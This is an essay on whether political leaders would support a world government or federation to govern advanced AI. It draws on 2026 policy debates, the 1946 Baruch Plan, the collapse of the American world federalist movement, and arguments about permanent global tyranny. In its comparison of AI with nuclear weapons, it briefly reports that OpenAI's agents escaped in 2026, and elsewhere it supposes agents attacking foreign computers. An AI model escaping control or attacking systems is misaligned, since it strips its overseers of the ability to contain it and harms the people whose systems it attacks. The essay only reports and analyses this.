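American hostility to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities, shows how a leading state may react to an authority above it. The court, which the World Federalist Movement helped create, comes as close as almost any existing institution to the federalists' idea of law that applies directly to individuals. In his September speech, Trump called it a "rogue institution" and urged every member to resign, according to Republic World's *‘No Global Government, No Global Taxes’*. A federation that could arrest the directors of American AI companies would presumably meet at least as much hostility.

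Opponents can also call a proposal "globalist", a word that suggests disloyalty to one's own country, even if nobody has proposed a world government. The September appeal contained no global police, taxes or laws, yet Trump warned of a "globalist scheme" a day later. The conservative news site RedState ran *Trump* (2026) under a headline promising that globalists would never control the technology.

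People who want more international control speak defensively. Stubb would personally like an agency similar to the IAEA, but he left its form open so that distrust of the UN would not defeat the initiative, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). In 2025 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, insisted that the organization's work on AI did not consist of "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported. This suggests that advocates fear the label "world government". It is less clear that the label loses votes, although Americans were much more hostile to a world government when a survey gave them no reassuring description of it.

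A leader who overcame these fears would still need the consent of a legislature. A US president can sign a treaty, but two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block it. Bill Clinton signed the treaty on the International Criminal Court in 2000, and no president has ever sent it to the Senate. Winning a two-thirds majority is difficult but possible. In 2010 the Senate approved a nuclear arms treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26. A federation that could make laws for Americans and arrest them would probably also require a constitutional amendment, which 38 of the 50 states would have to ratify. Trump needed no such vote to open a channel with China, and presidents tend to make small agreements partly because they can make them alone.

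Finally, a politician who proposes a world government alone achieves nothing if other countries refuse. Speaking up is worthwhile only if the value of success, multiplied by the amount the proposal raises the chance of success, is greater than what the politician loses at home. Suppose the plan needs five governments, each with an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, all five will agree about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If one of them is certain to refuse, the chance is zero. While the United States is firmly opposed, a proposal from the prime minister of a small country barely raises the chance of success.

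Politicians can reduce this problem by acting together. When 22 leaders sign the same text on the same day, none of them stands out, though a text they can all sign is likely to be cautious. Politicians can also promise to join only if others do. Stubb said he wanted to build momentum until the United States and China joined, and a refusal today may not be permanent.

### What alarmed politicians ask for instead

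Some politicians fear superintelligence enough to want a ban but still do not propose a world government. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban. On 8 September, the British member of Parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international agreement. Within days, more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it.

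These accounts of the two bills come from *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, which drafted the British proposal. He thinks a national ban is useless unless other countries are also prevented from building superintelligence, but he adds that this "does not mean a global regulator." He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, using "credible deterrence" and Western control over the supply of advanced chips.

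Miotti's plan would avoid the word "globalist" but not the loss of sovereignty. A country outside the coalition would have to obey a rule it had no part in making, or face the consequences. In a federation, the same country would at least have a vote. The plan is easier for an American or British politician to defend because most of the sovereignty lost would be that of other countries.

Burnham has asked for less than a ban. On 30 November 2026 he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial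 use. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, had already told the Security Council that Britain wanted a single set of global standards. Burnham's plan relies on governments to carry out those standards. Sobel would have Britain ban superintelligence first and then persuade others, while Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

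France's president, Emmanuel Macron, whose country had convened the Security Council meeting, also proposed only cooperation. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. It includes the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A federalist would agree about states and companies, but might not agree about an international organisation.

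An official can tell AI companies to stop without offering any foreign body the power to make them. Vice President JD Vance has also sounded alarmed at times, and Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But in Paris in 2025, Vance had tried to move the international conversation from safety to opportunity. Kratsios (2026) recalled this with approval in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

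Many experienced officials may hold back because they don't think a world government is necessary or safe, a simple explanation that talk of incentives can obscure. If fear of voters were the main reason, people who had left government should be bolder. But an open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, not a world government, and its signatories included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. None of the three had an election to lose. The letter is weak evidence, though, because people who sign a letter can't add demands of their own.

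### China's position

China's government is friendlier to the UN than the Trump administration is, but it has not proposed an authority above states either. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI, but said that countries supplying AI to others should respect the recipients' sovereignty. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the Security Council that China wanted the UN to play "a central role in AI governance".

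A year later China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Fu also said every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against powers that seek "digital hegemony". He seems to have meant the United States, though he did not name it.

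China gives up little by taking this position. It can veto any binding decision of the Security Council, and limits on the most advanced AI would first affect the country in the lead. Trump suspects this, and told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". Xi's concern about human control may still be sincere, but China's support for the UN is poor evidence that China would obey a world government, especially one that could inspect its data centres without its consent.

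### Accountability to voters

The best argument for sovereignty is that people should be able to remove those who make their laws, a principle most supporters of democracy accept. Kratsios appealed to it when he told the Security Council that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk.

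Americans who dislike their country's AI policy can vote against the president and Congress. If a world authority made the policy and every adult on Earth had one vote, Americans would cast about 4% of the votes and could lose even if they all voted the same way. Most of the other voters would follow different news in different languages, so they would struggle to agree on whom to blame for a bad decision, let alone on a replacement. The next American election could not bring back the power the country had given away. If the world authority chose a bad rule, no country would be free to try a better one and show the others that it worked.

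Altman drew a different conclusion from the same principle that week. He told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that "governments accountable to the people that they serve" must help shape them, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said this would require cooperation at the international level.

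Accountability at home also doesn't protect people from decisions made abroad. Kenyans can't vote out the American officials who decide how closely to supervise OpenAI, even though its agents could attack Kenyan computers. Americans have the same problem. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would save the United States from a pandemic that someone abroad created with AI's help. If people should have a say in decisions that could kill them, some of those decisions need an electorate larger than one country's.

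The Trump administration has not applied its own argument consistently. It asked the G20 not to regulate AI three weeks before Kratsios told other countries to legislate for their own people. In June 2026 Helberg (2026), a senior State Department official, wrote in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that it was "backward and counterproductive" for every country to build its own AI. A government that relies on American systems can still pass laws, but American companies and officials decide what those systems do and whether that government may buy them.

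The argument from accountability counts against a world government, even if the people who use it are inconsistent, but it counts much less against a treaty. If Congress approved a treaty on AI and kept the right to withdraw, American voters would still have the last word, so accountability does not justify rejecting every form of global governance. The argument is also stronger against an agency of appointed experts than against an elected federation. Whether a federation would be accountable depends on whether voters could really remove its government.

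### The campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly

Some politicians do support a first step towards a world parliament. Democracy Without Borders' *Andreas Bummel*, a profile of the organisation's director, reports that more than 1,500 parliamentarians from over 100 countries have backed the campaign he leads for a UN Parliamentary Assembly.

The assembly would start as an advisory body, made up mainly of members of national parliaments. The General Assembly could create it by a vote under Article 22 of the UN Charter, and no country could veto the decision. But the General Assembly can't make laws that bind countries, so it can't give that power to a body it creates. The new assembly could debate AI, question UN officials and publish recommendations, but it could not order a country to close a data centre. Campaigners hope that voters will one day elect its members directly and that it will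 gain real powers. A binding legislature would need an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify.

The world has roughly 44,000 national parliamentarians, so the 1,500 supporters would be about 3% of them even if all still held seats. Many must have left office since the campaign began collecting names in 2007. Backing it also carries little political risk, since few voters will ever hear of it and an advisory assembly would take no power from any national parliament. The list is evidence that some politicians will openly back the idea of a global parliament, but we can't tell from it how many of the 1,500 would support one that could overrule their own.

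## What happened when politicians backed world government in the 1940s?

American politicians were once much more willing to back world government. In 1946 the US government offered to give up its atomic bombs and put the industry behind them under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1949 more than a hundred members of Congress sponsored a resolution in favour of a world federation, which Congress never passed. By the mid-1950s the main American federalist organisation had lost more than half its members.

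### How the bomb made the idea respectable

An account on the site of Human Dignity and Humiliation Studies traces the revival of interest in world government to 1939, when the League of Nations was collapsing and a few writers and campaigners concluded that only a federal government could keep the peace. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made their argument seem urgent, because there was no defence against atomic bombs and other countries would soon build them. Federalists argued that if sovereign states always ended up at war, people had to choose between world government and the end of civilisation.

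*JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) lists Albert Einstein, Winston Churchill and two justices of the US Supreme Court among the supporters of some form of world government. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, wanted a world organisation that would end war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, President Harry Truman kept Tennyson's lines imagining a "Parliament of man" in his wallet.

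Yoder's *The United World Federalists* reports that 53 of the 65 congressional candidates who answered a questionnaire in 1946 favoured turning the UN into a federation that made laws by majority vote. But hundreds more candidates were running, and those who liked the idea were probably more likely to reply.

### The Baruch Plan

The US government's own proposal covered only atomic energy. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants, led in practice by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control it. They concluded that inspection alone would fail, because the same plants can make fuel for reactors and material for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own and run everything dangerous. If only the authority could operate enrichment plants, any national plant would break the rules, and inspectors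 wouldn't have to guess what its owners intended. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that no country could seize them all if the system broke down.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States, made the plan harsher and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The text of the speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes roughly this sequence:

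1. Countries agree on a charter that fixes the authority's powers and the stages in which it takes them up.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over every plant that makes dangerous amounts of bomb material, and it alone may do research on atomic explosives. Countries may still run safer activities, such as research reactors, under licence.
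4. Its inspectors have free access to look for secret mines and plants.
5. Once the controls work and penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and gives the authority all its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

Historians disagree about who would have owned the mines under Baruch's plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says the authority would have owned them, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think Baruch meant to leave mining and refining to private industry. Baruch promised the authority "dominion" over raw materials and left the details for later.

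Baruch's harshest addition was punishment for violators. He named five offences, from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence, and wanted countries to agree on the penalties in advance. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He wanted to avoid delay because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. He also suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

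Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey raw materials | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US gives them up once controls work | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The authority runs them | Countries keep them |
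| Punishment | International | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Cannot protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and its laboratories while the United States went on making bombs. If the United States then withdrew, it would have kept a list of Soviet targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that Washington was asking the Russians to reveal their only two bargaining chips, the state of their research and the size of their ore deposits, before it decided whether to commit to a deal. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

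In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. A New Zealand official report printed in 1949, from the National Library of New Zealand, records a later Soviet offer to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time. By then, little trust remained. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

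Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have saved the talks. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, also suggests that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement. American officials had given up by mid-1946 and carried on mainly for propaganda. They were in no hurry, because General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually told them that the Soviet Union needed another twenty years, when in fact it needed less than four. The American lead was also smaller than almost anyone knew, since the United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946.

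### Was it a democratic world government?

Some AI campaigners overstate what the plan would have created. Guerreschi (2024) claims in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* that it would have amounted to "a federal and democratic world government".

Baruch's plan was partly federal. The authority would have run plants inside member countries, and national atomic agencies would have had to obey it wherever its work required. But it would have governed only one industry, with no parliament, no power to tax and no army. Baruch limited the loss of the veto to atomic matters and promised to interfere as little as possible in countries' economies. He hoped that success would lead to controls on other weapons, and eventually to the end of war, but none of his 14 measures provided for either. Punishing a major violator would have meant a war that the member states had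 to fight themselves.

It is wrong to call Baruch's proposed authority democratic, because nobody would have elected it. Baruch didn't explain who would govern it. He said only that its staff should be competent and, as far as possible, international. According to Guerreschi, the governing body would have been modelled on the Security Council, with 11 member states but no veto. In that case, governments, including Stalin's, would have chosen the members, and the United States and its friends could have expected to win most votes. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation predicted that any such organisation would in reality be American. The plan was a treaty with an unusually powerful agency, but it went much further than anything the 22 leaders asked for in September 2026.

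The history also gives little support to Guerreschi's view that an assembly without vetoes could succeed where the plan failed. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out in 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided, so abolishing the veto would change almost nothing. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates who praised the speech in public called the veto clause "unrealistic" among themselves. Stalin could block the plan by staying out and building a bomb, and no assembly could have prevented that.

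### The American world federalists

A popular movement called for a world federation, which Baruch had not offered. In February 1947 five groups with about 18,000 members merged to form the United World Federalists, which wanted the federation to have just enough power to prevent war. Its first president was Cord Meyer, a young Marine veteran who had lost an eye on Guam. By 1949 the organisation had about 45,000 members in 720 local chapters, and that June 8,000 people filled part of Madison Square Garden to hear Justice William O. Douglas support the cause.

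The federalists had the most success in state legislatures. Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer who lobbied almost alone, had persuaded 16 of them to endorse world federation by 1948. Wofford and Daley count endorsements from more than half of the 48 legislatures between 1941 and 1951. In a joint resolution kept by the Maryland State Archives, Maryland's legislators compared the League of Nations to the Articles of Confederation, the weak union that came before the US Constitution. Six states went further and applied for a convention to amend the Constitution so that the United States could join a world government. Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* lists them as California, Connecticut, Florida, Maine, New Jersey and North Carolina.

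Connecticut's voters had already approved the idea in a 1948 referendum, by 130,548 to 11,467. That is 92% in favor, but roughly 880,000 people in the state voted for president the same day, so fewer than one in six of them voted on world government.

National polls were favourable too. In 1946, Gallup found that 54% of Americans wanted the UN to control the armed forces of all nations, "including the U.S." Inkstick's *HG Wells and the War to End War* cites a 1947 Gallup poll in which 56% favoured strengthening the UN into a world government, and Meyer cited a 1948 Roper poll in which 63% supported a strong federation. These figures are well above the 45% of Americans who backed a democratic world government for global issues in 2019. But wording mattered then as well. In October 1945, only 17% wanted to control the bomb through the Security Council, while 67% liked the idea of the major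 countries agreeing never to use it.

In June 1949, supporters in Congress introduced House Concurrent Resolution 64, which would have made it "a fundamental objective" of US foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation. The federation would be open to all nations and have limited powers to make and enforce laws against aggression. Wofford and Daley count 91 sponsors in the House and 21 in the Senate, about a fifth of each chamber. The sponsors included John F. Kennedy, Gerald Ford, Hubert Humphrey and Christian Herter, who later became Eisenhower's secretary of state.

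Members of Congress risked little by sponsoring the resolution, which would have expressed an opinion without binding anyone. They could support a distant goal without saying what the United States would give up to reach it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation* (1950) records two days of hearings, on 12 and 13 October 1949. The Senate debated a similar resolution in 1950, according to Pointer (2019). Neither chamber adopted the goal.

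### The collapse

The first hearings came weeks after news of the Soviet bomb. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South, and Americans were soon fighting communist armies. That year witnesses from the Veterans of Foreign Wars and patriotic societies told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United World Federalists were subversive. Joseph Kamp, a right-wing pamphleteer, published *We Must Abolish These United States*, which listed the members of Congress who had supported the group.

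State legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions. Virginia's senators now objected that world government would mean surrendering national sovereignty, though the idea had always involved that. In 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill to deny funds to any organisation that promoted "one world government or world citizenship". Its main target was UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Decades later, Connecticut's House voted unanimously to withdraw its call for a convention.

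The federalists responded by trying to prove their patriotism. Alan Cranston, their president and later a US senator, announced that they barred communists from membership. After a federalist play in Maryland, his successor, Norman Cousins, replied to an American Legion official, "My real flag is the U.S. flag". Meyer left in 1951 for a government post, which turned out to be at the CIA. Between 1951 and 1956, the organisation's membership fell from about 40,000 to 17,000 and its income fell from $180,000 to $65,000.

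### What caused it?

Soviet hostility, the obvious explanation, can't account for the timing. By the end of 1946 the Soviet Union had already refused international control of the bomb, yet the federalists more than doubled their membership over the next two years. Still, a world federation without the Soviet Union would have been an alliance against it, and Moscow never showed any interest in joining. The Soviet government had some reason to stay out. It could expect to lose most votes in any world body of the time, and an editor at the *Christian Century* pointed out in 1948 that if it had no veto, such a vote might even authorise an atomic attack on it.

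The accusations of disloyalty fit the timing of the membership loss better. Membership fell by only about 5,000 between 1949 and 1951, despite the Soviet bomb and the first year of the Korean War. Most of the loss came afterwards, when a teacher or minister who joined risked being called a communist. The wider peace movement suffered too. Culture of Peace quotes the historian Lawrence Wittner, who called this period the movement's "midcentury nadir". Still, it's hard to separate the accusations from the war, since they would have frightened fewer people if Americans had not been dying in Korea.

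Yoder puts much of the blame on the federalists themselves. They had argued that nationalism was the danger, then tried to show that they were better nationalists than their accusers. By supporting the UN as a tool against the Soviet Union, they gave people little reason to belong to a separate movement. Cousins later agreed that the movement "was strongest when its message was purest". This may explain why so many members left, but a purer message probably wouldn't have won over the public, because the federalists would have had to persuade a country at war with communists to share a government with Stalin.

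The movement was also divided from early on. Clarence Streit's followers wanted a union of the Atlantic democracies, which had its own resolution in Congress (UC San Diego Library, *The Atlantic Union Resolution*). Others wanted to bypass governments. The Harvard Crimson (1955) describes a "People's World Convention" in Geneva in 1951 that was meant to have one delegate for every million people on Earth. Tennessee sent two, but few others came. A committee at the University of Chicago drafted a world constitution.

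These divisions probably did less harm than the other causes, since the movement had grown in spite of them. The deepest division was over the Soviet Union. Critics such as the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. doubted that a constitution could unite people who had so little in common. Cranston replied that people set up governments precisely because they find it hard to live together in peace. In 1950 the federalists' assembly insisted on a federation open to everyone, but a year later it accepted a partial one if the Soviet Union would not or could not join.

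### Does it take a catastrophe?

Many federalists thought persuasion would not be enough to create a world government, but expected that a disaster would. Kant had argued in 1784 that the suffering of war would eventually drive states into a federation. Ghassim and Pauli recount that Emery Reves, whose 1945 book *The Anatomy of Peace* inspired the movement, was among those who thought the Second World War should bring about a world government. People who expect governments to act on AI only after an accident hold a similar view.

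The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second, which is the best evidence that major wars can lead governments to create international institutions. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that a sense of crisis, together with a frightening new technology, allowed officials to consider plans they would normally have dismissed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control in 1944, and Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing a crime. Within a year of Hiroshima, similar ideas had become US policy.

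Guerreschi draws the opposite lesson, that scientists' foresight mattered more than Hiroshima. Scientists did have the idea first, but they could not get governments to adopt it before August 1945.

However, the worst war in history produced a UN in which the great powers kept their vetoes, and countries had signed its Charter before the first atomic bomb fell. The bomb led only to a commission that failed. COVID-19 killed millions of people but did not lead to any authority over states. A catastrophe seems to make governments willing to create new institutions, but the form these take still depends on what the most powerful governments will accept.

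Catastrophe is also not always necessary, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their nuclear weapons in 1972 without a nuclear war. Guerreschi's example is the International Criminal Court, which the World Federalist Movement and Trinidad and Tobago promoted until 124 states had joined. The United States, Russia and China are not among them, so the court is better evidence for modest institutions than for a world government.

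Fear can also turn people against one another. When Americans learned in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been trying to get atomic secrets, support for international control fell. Some of the people who most feared atomic war wanted to start one while only the United States had the bomb. General Arnold, who had called for a world organisation to end war, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting atomic weapons. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. A disaster is probably more likely to lead to cooperation if people blame the technology rather than an enemy.

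### The comparison with AI

Guerreschi compares the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946 with the United States and China today, two rivals racing for a technology that could destroy both. Zaidi and Dafoe also see similarities between the two periods. In both, the science is complex and moves quickly, people disagree about its effects, and some influential people think it could end civilisation. They value the 1940s mainly as a rare case in which officials of the leading country seriously considered giving up its lead.

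But Zaidi and Dafoe think AI would be harder to control in most respects. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, while private companies build most AI. In 1946 atomic energy had almost no commercial value, so a monopoly would have disrupted little, whereas AI is already used throughout the economy. Nuclear materials and tests are easier to monitor. And a country that can answer any attack with a devastating one gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. They also wrote in 2021 that accidents with AI could sound far-fetched, while everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. That difference has narrowed since OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, though the escape was less destructive than the bombing of Hiroshima.

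In the 1940s, the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of 2021 had less reason to see every gain by a rival as a loss, which would favour world government for AI. Relations between the United States and China since then have given that view less support.

Campaigners who cite the plan disagree about what to copy. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity, so an agreement on AI should make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear precedent for targeted enforcement is the IAEA, which governments set up in 1957, 11 years after Baruch's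 speech. It can inspect nuclear plants but doesn't own them.

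## Could a world government become a dictatorship that never ends?

A world government could become a dictatorship, as any government can, and it would probably be harder to remove than a national dictatorship. Whether it could last forever is much less certain, and depends mostly on how much other countries contributed to the fall of past dictatorships.

The argument from tyranny runs in four steps:

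1. Any government, including a democratic one, may turn into a dictatorship.
2. Dictatorships have ended when rivals defeated them, when the example of freer countries undermined them, when people left in large numbers, or when a new leader did not want to carry on.
3. A world government would have no rivals, no freer neighbours and no places of refuge, and its future leaders would never have seen anything better.
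4. One failure could therefore be permanent.

A world dictatorship that never ends would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a permanent global tyranny an enforced unrecoverable dystopia, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

### Kant, Arendt and Rawls

The most famous version of this fear comes from Kant, who wrote in 1795 that laws lose their force as a government's range expands. A "soulless despotism" then destroys "the seed of good" and finally collapses into anarchy. Two years earlier he had warned that a world state might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. Kant expected this despotism to collapse, so he did not predict a dictatorship that never ends.

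Scholars also disagree about what Kant was warning against. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by force, and Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. If either is right, his objection doesn't apply to a federation that countries join freely. Fang defends the usual reading in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), arguing that Kant knew most states began in violence, so whether a state is despotic must depend on how it governs now, not on how it began.

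Fang then tries to explain why Kant thought a world state would govern worse. In Kant's theory, a public that argues about politics restrains its rulers, but the affairs of a world state would be too remote from most people's lives to hold their interest. Its rulers would also have no foreign competitors, so they would not need to allow the freedom on which trade and education depend. Fang offers this as a new interpretation, so it is safer to credit Kant with the warning than with the whole explanation.

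Hannah Arendt, who wrote a classic study of totalitarianism, called world government "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny" (quoted in Koenig-Archibugi, *The Universal Republic*, 2024). She was thinking of a single force that held all the means of violence, with no other sovereign able to check it. Her objection would apply even to an elected world government.

The American philosopher John Rawls, who said he was following Kant, expected in 1999 that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife", in which regions fought for their freedom. Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, complains that Rawls and others dismissed the idea just by citing what Kant had written two centuries earlier. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr did give a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought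 the world's peoples had so little in common that a world government would need authoritarian methods to hold them together.

Rawls's two outcomes are very different dangers. A government too weak to prevent constant rebellion is unlikely to rule forever, so evidence that a world state would be fragile counts against its tyranny being permanent. Anyone who fears a permanent dictatorship has to explain how it would stay strong.

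### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan tried to do this in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote about totalitarian regimes, which are dictatorships that seek to control nearly all of social and private life. The main ones of the twentieth century did not last long, and Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

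Caplan concluded that the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes ended mostly through luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he started a war and lost it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work for themselves, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control. In Caplan's view, the Soviet and Maoist systems ended because new leaders would no longer accept the losses "in lives and wealth", not because the systems had become impossible to sustain.

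Caplan thinks that the new leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can try to prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan added that new technology might help it screen out disloyal officials or keep its leader alive much longer.

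This explanation rests on very few cases. Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one case. The explanation also applies less well to ordinary dictatorships, which he says have been quite durable and suffer less from comparison with other countries, because many of them provide a reasonable standard of living. If foreign examples seldom bring these dictatorships down, losing those examples under a world government would make less difference.

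Foreign countries can also help a dictator. Caplan cites George Orwell's idea in *1984* that three hostile superstates keep one another's regimes in power, since each can use the others to maintain its people's fervour. A reader commenting on a post by Caplan at Econlib (2005) similarly argued that a world government would deprive a would-be despot of an external enemy, the usual excuse for emergency powers. This advantage is real but limited, because rulers can also invent enemies at home, as Stalin did.

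#### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. The table gives his overall estimate and his estimates under particular conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
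| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The risk is 250 times higher with one country than with at least as many as today. Part of this difference follows by definition, because a single government can hardly rule the world while the number of independent countries stays the same. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 0.1% about how many people would live under separate dictatorships.

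Caplan's estimates are also hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter. If the overall probability is 5%, and it would be 25% in a world with one country, the chance of such a world is at most 20% (0.05 / 0.25). Yet Caplan wrote that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least an even chance, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%. His figures could be consistent if countries survived inside a federation, so that their number did not fall to one, but then the 25% would not apply to the kind of world government that most advocates want.

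Caplan offered the numbers as guesses to clarify the debate. He wrote at Econlib (2008) that the danger was worth thinking about but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

### Nowhere to go

Ilya Somin, a law professor, puts more weight on the ability to emigrate from a badly governed country. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he describes himself as a cosmopolitan who favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders. He supports migration because people need to be able to leave, and he opposes world government for the same reason.

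Somin thinks that moving is often a better way to choose a government than voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. People who move to another country do get a different government, so they have good reason to learn about it first. Somin also thinks that voters would understand a world government even less well than their own. If it became corrupt or oppressive, they could not escape it by moving.

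Emigration can help end a dictatorship as well as save the people who leave. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which helped bring down their government within months. But emigrants need another country to admit them, and many people under dictatorships today cannot find one. Somin accepts that a world government might open the borders between its members, letting people still choose among national policies. He doubts that it would, since many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. Allowing member countries to leave would also preserve some way out, but a country that left could then build the AI that the federation had forbidden.

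Somin also expects a world democracy to be more fragile than an established national one, because most of its citizens would have little or no experience of liberal democracy. He thinks the world's average level of political development is closer to Germany's in 1933 or Russia's in 1917 than to that of the modern United States.

### The arithmetic of failure and recovery

To show how a small risk builds up, Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. He writes that this adds up to a 37% chance over a century, but 37% is the chance that the government avoids dictatorship for all 100 years (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is about 63%, which makes his argument stronger.

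This calculation still leaves out recovery. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship, and *r* the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy again. In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance, so the share of time spent under dictatorship settles at *p* / (*p* + *r*). If *p* is 1% and *r* is 2%, democracy lasts 100 years on average and dictatorship lasts 50, so dictatorship takes up a third of the time. If *r* is zero, the share of time spent under dictatorship approaches 100%.

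The table starts with a democracy and gives the chance that people will be living under a dictatorship at various later dates.

| Yearly risk of failure (*p*) | Yearly chance of recovery (*r*) | After 100 years | After 500 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
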